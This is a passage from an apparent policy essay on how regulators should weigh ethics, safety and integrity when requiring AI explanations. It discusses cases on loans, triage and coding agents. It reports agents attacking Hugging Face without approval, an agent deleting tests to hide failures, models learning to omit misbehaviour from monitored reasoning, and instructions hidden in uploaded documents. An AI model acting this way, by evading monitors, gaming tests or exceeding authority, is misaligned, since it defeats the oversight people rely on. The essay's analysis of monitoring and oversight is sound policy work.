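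Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar gap in collaboration. Among 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. They classified papers by keywords, and by that measure just over half of the researchers with at least two papers had worked on topics from both fields, so individuals may be less confined to one field than the 83.1 percent suggests.

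Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two arguments. The distraction argument is that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially people in marginalised groups. The scoping argument, made in reply, is that ethics researchers ask for things, such as justice or inclusivity, that engineers cannot easily turn into a specification. The scoping argument is weak for explanation, because "tell her which records you used" is a usable specification.

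The fields also value different evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value research on human subjects less. Bo and colleagues warn of a precedent in explainable AI, where researchers built methods on an assumption that the experiments on over-reliance later undercut. A field that rarely studies people could repeat that mistake.

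### Ethics first, because people are being harmed now

The argument for putting ethics first starts from people whom automated decisions have already harmed, such as the Washington teachers and the Australian welfare claimants. Money and attention for oversight are limited, and known harms deserve more of both than disasters that may never happen. Regulators should therefore judge explanations mainly by what they do for the people affected and for the public.

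A 2023 editorial in *Nature* also argued that talk of existential risk, meaning roughly the risk of human extinction, distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with the editorial, quotes it as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument's premises. Such talk is supposed to cause the distraction by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates and turning legislators towards future systems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that academics, politicians and civil society groups, as well as executives, signed the best-known public statement about the risk.

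Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reading headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

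This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but the distraction argument is also about budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Colorado pays for 0.4 of a post to enforce its AI law, so it has to neglect some problems.

The harder problem for this position is that present harms no longer fall within one field. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without approval. A regulator who put present harms first would have to deal with it too, and sending loan applicants better explanation letters would not have prevented it.

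### Safety first, because the worst failures are irreversible

The safety-first position is that regulators should secure evidence about how capable AI systems reason before anything else. The argument is that these systems could cause failures that leave nobody able to appeal, and that such evidence makes those failures less likely. An applicant wrongly refused a loan, by contrast, can appeal and perhaps get it a month late.

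Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways that AI might cause a catastrophe. One is accident or misuse. They mention that researchers showed a system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is that a system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If such a system were also far more capable than people, they might not be able to correct it.

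One objection is that ordinary decisions can be irreversible too, as when a hospital wrongly sends home an asthmatic patient who then dies. Defenders can reply that a catastrophe would affect vastly more people and could destroy the institutions that correct mistakes. This is a strong reason to spend a lot on preventing even unlikely catastrophes, provided the spending makes them less likely.

The severity of catastrophic harm is a stronger reason to spend more on preventing it than to let safety set the standard for every system. A country might spend far more on preventing explosions at chemical plants than on food labels and still require bakeries to list allergens. A lender's scoring formula could never cause a catastrophe, so it would pass a test for catastrophic risk even if it counted other people's missed payments against applicants.

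For evidence to make failures less likely, someone also has to act on it. Davies and Bearman conclude from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Integrity first, because it needs no agreement on values

People disagree about what AI systems should value, and regulators who wait for agreement may never get it. If everyone can accept that a system's reasoning should be open to verification, Lee proposes, regulators can require only that and let institutions choose systems whose values match their own.

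Lee's requirements are less neutral than they may seem. One of them, "agency protection", requires AI to assist human judgement rather than replace it, and not to covertly steer people towards conclusions. That is an attractive principle, but it is a value that some people would reject. For example, a health service might reasonably let a well-tested system make certain routine decisions alone.

The institution's choice of model also may not protect the patient's values. A hospital that compares models can pick one whose priorities it shares, but the patient has no say in that choice and may have different priorities.

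Even people who agree that integrity should be the standard have to set priorities. Kasneci and Kasneci note that letting a system retrieve documents can improve its factual accuracy but can also weaken its resistance to attack, because a document may contain hostile instructions. A regulator has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, which cannot be determined by a verification procedure.

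Nearly everyone wants to know that nobody has secretly altered a model and that its records are true, so this more modest part of the proposal is the easiest to agree on. An applicant cannot use a false record to contest a decision, and a safety auditor cannot learn much from one. Integrity in this sense is necessary for both ethics and safety, which is a reason to require it everywhere but not to let it replace them.

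### Dividing by audience and stakes

The remaining position is that no single framing should govern everything. *GFGE* (2026) observes that developers, experts and affected people ask different questions about the same system. Regulators should therefore set a standard for each audience and ask for more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends sorting people into audiences by their goals, because professional titles can mislead. A loan officer, for example, is a user when she reviews applications but a decision subject when the bank's software rates her own work.

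Companies should not decide by themselves which decisions are minor or which applicants need only a summary, since they benefit from using those categories. They may also be unable to see the stakes, which for someone like Kyle Behm depended on what many employers did. A legislature or regulator can look at a whole sector, and it answers to the public for how it sets the categories. It may still set them badly, so people who are wrongly classified need a way to challenge it.

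Explanations for different audiences may also contradict one another. A bank might tell the applicant that her income was too low but tell the regulator that she had missed a payment. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) suggests connecting every version of the explanation to the same record of evidence, claims and test results, and reviewing the versions whenever a claim changes. Not everyone can see the whole record, because it may contain other people's data, but an auditor could compare each version with it.

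Even when explanations are consistent, their aims still conflict. It would be better for a regulator to guarantee each audience a minimum that the other aims cannot remove, and have an independent body settle the rest, than to weigh all the interests afresh in each conflict, because the best-funded party would probably win most of those. Under this rule, the loan applicant would always get the facts the lender used about her and the rule it applied. Safety auditors would always get access to reasoning that nobody had trained to look good. The public would always learn who approved the system and what kinds of information the company had withheld. The Court of Justice already requires something similar for trade secrets.

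### A refused loan

If the lender refuses our applicant because of another customer's missed payment, the ethics-first standard serves her best by giving her the record she needs to contest the refusal.

A safety-first regulator would probably never look at her case. If it tested the lender's model at all, it would look for faults that affect many people, and one misfiled payment is not a fault in the model. An integrity standard would help if it required the lender to record where each fact came from, because a reviewer could then trace the payment to the wrong account. But the standard would allow a rule that was unfair to tenants, as long as the lender applied it openly and consistently.

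Dividing by audience gives the applicant what putting ethics first would give her, and adds checks she could not make herself. A security auditor, for instance, would check whether another applicant had hidden an instruction to recommend approval in the bank statement he uploaded, and whether the lender's language model had followed it.

### A hospital triage model

A hospital uses a model to decide which patients in its emergency department doctors should see first. Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive each week and 50 of them need treatment within an hour. The hospital can set the model's threshold in two ways:

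| Threshold | Patients marked urgent | Urgent patients found | Urgent patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 45 | 5 |
| High | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The low threshold misses fewer urgent patients, but the 45 it finds share the fast queue with 155 others and may wait longer. Trials could measure how much harm each threshold causes. The hospital would still have to decide how to weigh a longer wait for many patients against a missed emergency for a few, and it owes the public a reason for its choice.

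Ethics first captures that duty, but it is a poor guide to what should happen in the waiting room. If a nurse spent three minutes explaining each patient's score, it would take 50 hours a week. Most patients would rather the nurse spent that time on treatment. They should be able to ask for reasons afterwards, and to tell someone immediately if the hospital has recorded a symptom wrongly.

Safety should set the standard for what the hospital does before it switches the model on. A dangerous pattern like the one about asthma could kill patients who would never learn of it, so the hospital needs people to look for such patterns and to test the model on the hospital's own patients. An integrity check could confirm that the supplier had not changed the model since those tests, but it could not help the hospital choose a threshold, because either threshold would be consistent and easy to verify.

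If the hospital writes a different explanation for each audience, the explanations may differ in content as well as wording. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents a system that writes different accounts of a prediction from one fixed set of feature attributions. For patients, it puts things they can act on ahead of the features with the largest attributions. This is sensible if a patient wants to know how to stay healthy. But if she waited five hours because a nurse had mistyped her oxygen level, a letter that began with her smoking would draw her attention away from the mistake. The hospital therefore has to know what she wants the explanation for, or else give her the main causes first and the advice separately.

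### A coding agent

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make its software tests run faster, and the agent changes thousands of lines of code overnight. The agent has not denied anyone anything, so there is no decision subject to receive an explanation.

The safety-first standard fits this case best. If the agent deletes a test, its action log will show the deletion, but its chain of thought may show whether it thought the test was redundant or wanted to hide a failure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has also said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the monitoring was not running.

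Davies and Bearman recommend measuring how much the reasoning adds, by comparing monitors that can read it with monitors that see only actions. The difference can be misleading without the totals, as in this invented example with 100 planted acts of sabotage:

| | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| New model, case A | 83 | 85 | 2 |
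| New model, case B | 60 | 62 | 2 |

In case A, monitoring of actions has improved and the company is as safe as before. In case B, the reasoning has stopped being useful and 23 more acts of sabotage go unnoticed. A developer that published only the difference would report the same number in both cases.

Integrity is nearly as important here. The company needs to know that nobody has planted a backdoor in the agent, and needs a record of who authorised each action. If the agent used a password it found in an old file, the record would show that nobody had given it permission, whatever the agent's reasons were. A general ranking of the agent's values would be much less useful.

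The ethics framing seems to have a role only after something goes wrong. The Hugging Face attack had a victim, even though the agents had made no decision about it like a bank's decision about an applicant. A company that lets agents act on the internet can harm people who never agreed to deal with it. They are owed an account of what happened and who allowed it, and the public has an interest in the rules under which such agents operate. But an account given after an attack can't replace a monitor that might have stopped it.

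The division by audience handles this case well only if someone has already classified the agent as high-stakes. The agent's access to passwords, networks and other people's systems makes it dangerous, even though its task sounds trivial. Regulators should therefore judge the stakes by what an agent can access as well as by what its user asked for.

### Reasoning for users and reasoning for monitors

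The company's engineers would probably like the agent's reasoning to be short and tidy, but a monitor needs the reasoning the agent would have written anyway. Training the agent to write reasoning that pleases readers could make that reasoning less informative, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

Some changes to a model's reasoning seem to harm monitorability less than others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that a model's ability to control the style of its reasoning or add material to it mostly correlated with higher monitorability, while the ability to suppress material sometimes correlated with lower monitorability. This suggests that a model that can put its reasoning under headings is not necessarily harder to monitor, although a correlation cannot establish that training for headings is harmless. However, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion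 Training* (2026) reports that controllable reasoning can reveal less even when nobody has trained the model to evade a monitor.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict by giving users a polished summary of a model's reasoning and leaving the original unchanged. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI showed users summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could show the full text or a summary, but left the reasoning out by default for some of its most capable models.

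This arrangement disadvantages the user, because she gets a summary of reasoning that may itself be unfaithful. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have few tools for checking summaries against the full reasoning. Auditors should therefore be able to compare a sample of summaries with the originals. For decisions about people, such as loan approvals, the lender should also send the applicant the facts it used, which do not depend on the model's account of its reasoning.

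Keeping the original reasoning untouched also takes care. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An outsider could make that judgement only because OpenAI had disclosed the mistake.

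### Detail that is unsafe to publish

An auditor may need to see a model's raw reasoning, the design of its network and the workings of its monitors. Davies and Bearman give two reasons not to publish this reasoning. It sometimes includes dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, and other companies could use it to train their own models.

Describing the monitors may be risky too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their reasoning. Since language models learn from public text, a developer that publishes a full description of its monitor might teach its next model how to avoid it.

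Davies and Bearman would therefore give raw reasoning and relevant design details only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may give access to raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's design that is highly relevant to assessing risk. Under both statements, the company decides what is proportionate or relevant.

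Restricted access also concentrates knowledge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers bridging the two fields disagree about how much central control over AI is justified, with safety concerns about misuse on one side and ethics concerns about power and access on the other. Accrediting auditors raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If only people acceptable to the developers can qualify, a welfare claimants' group or a critic of the industry may never see the evidence.

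Developers can still publish much of what auditors learn without releasing the raw material. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report on five things: outside access to the reasoning and the network's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has reported on each of these, but none has reported on all five. The three companies also use different tests, so a reader cannot tell which company's models are easiest to monitor.

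A public score is only as trustworthy as the people who checked it. An auditor who sees secret evidence should be free to publish her conclusion and to state what the company refused to show her. For the most dangerous systems, she should also be able to ask a regulator to delay a release, because a warning after release can't prevent the model's first harms.
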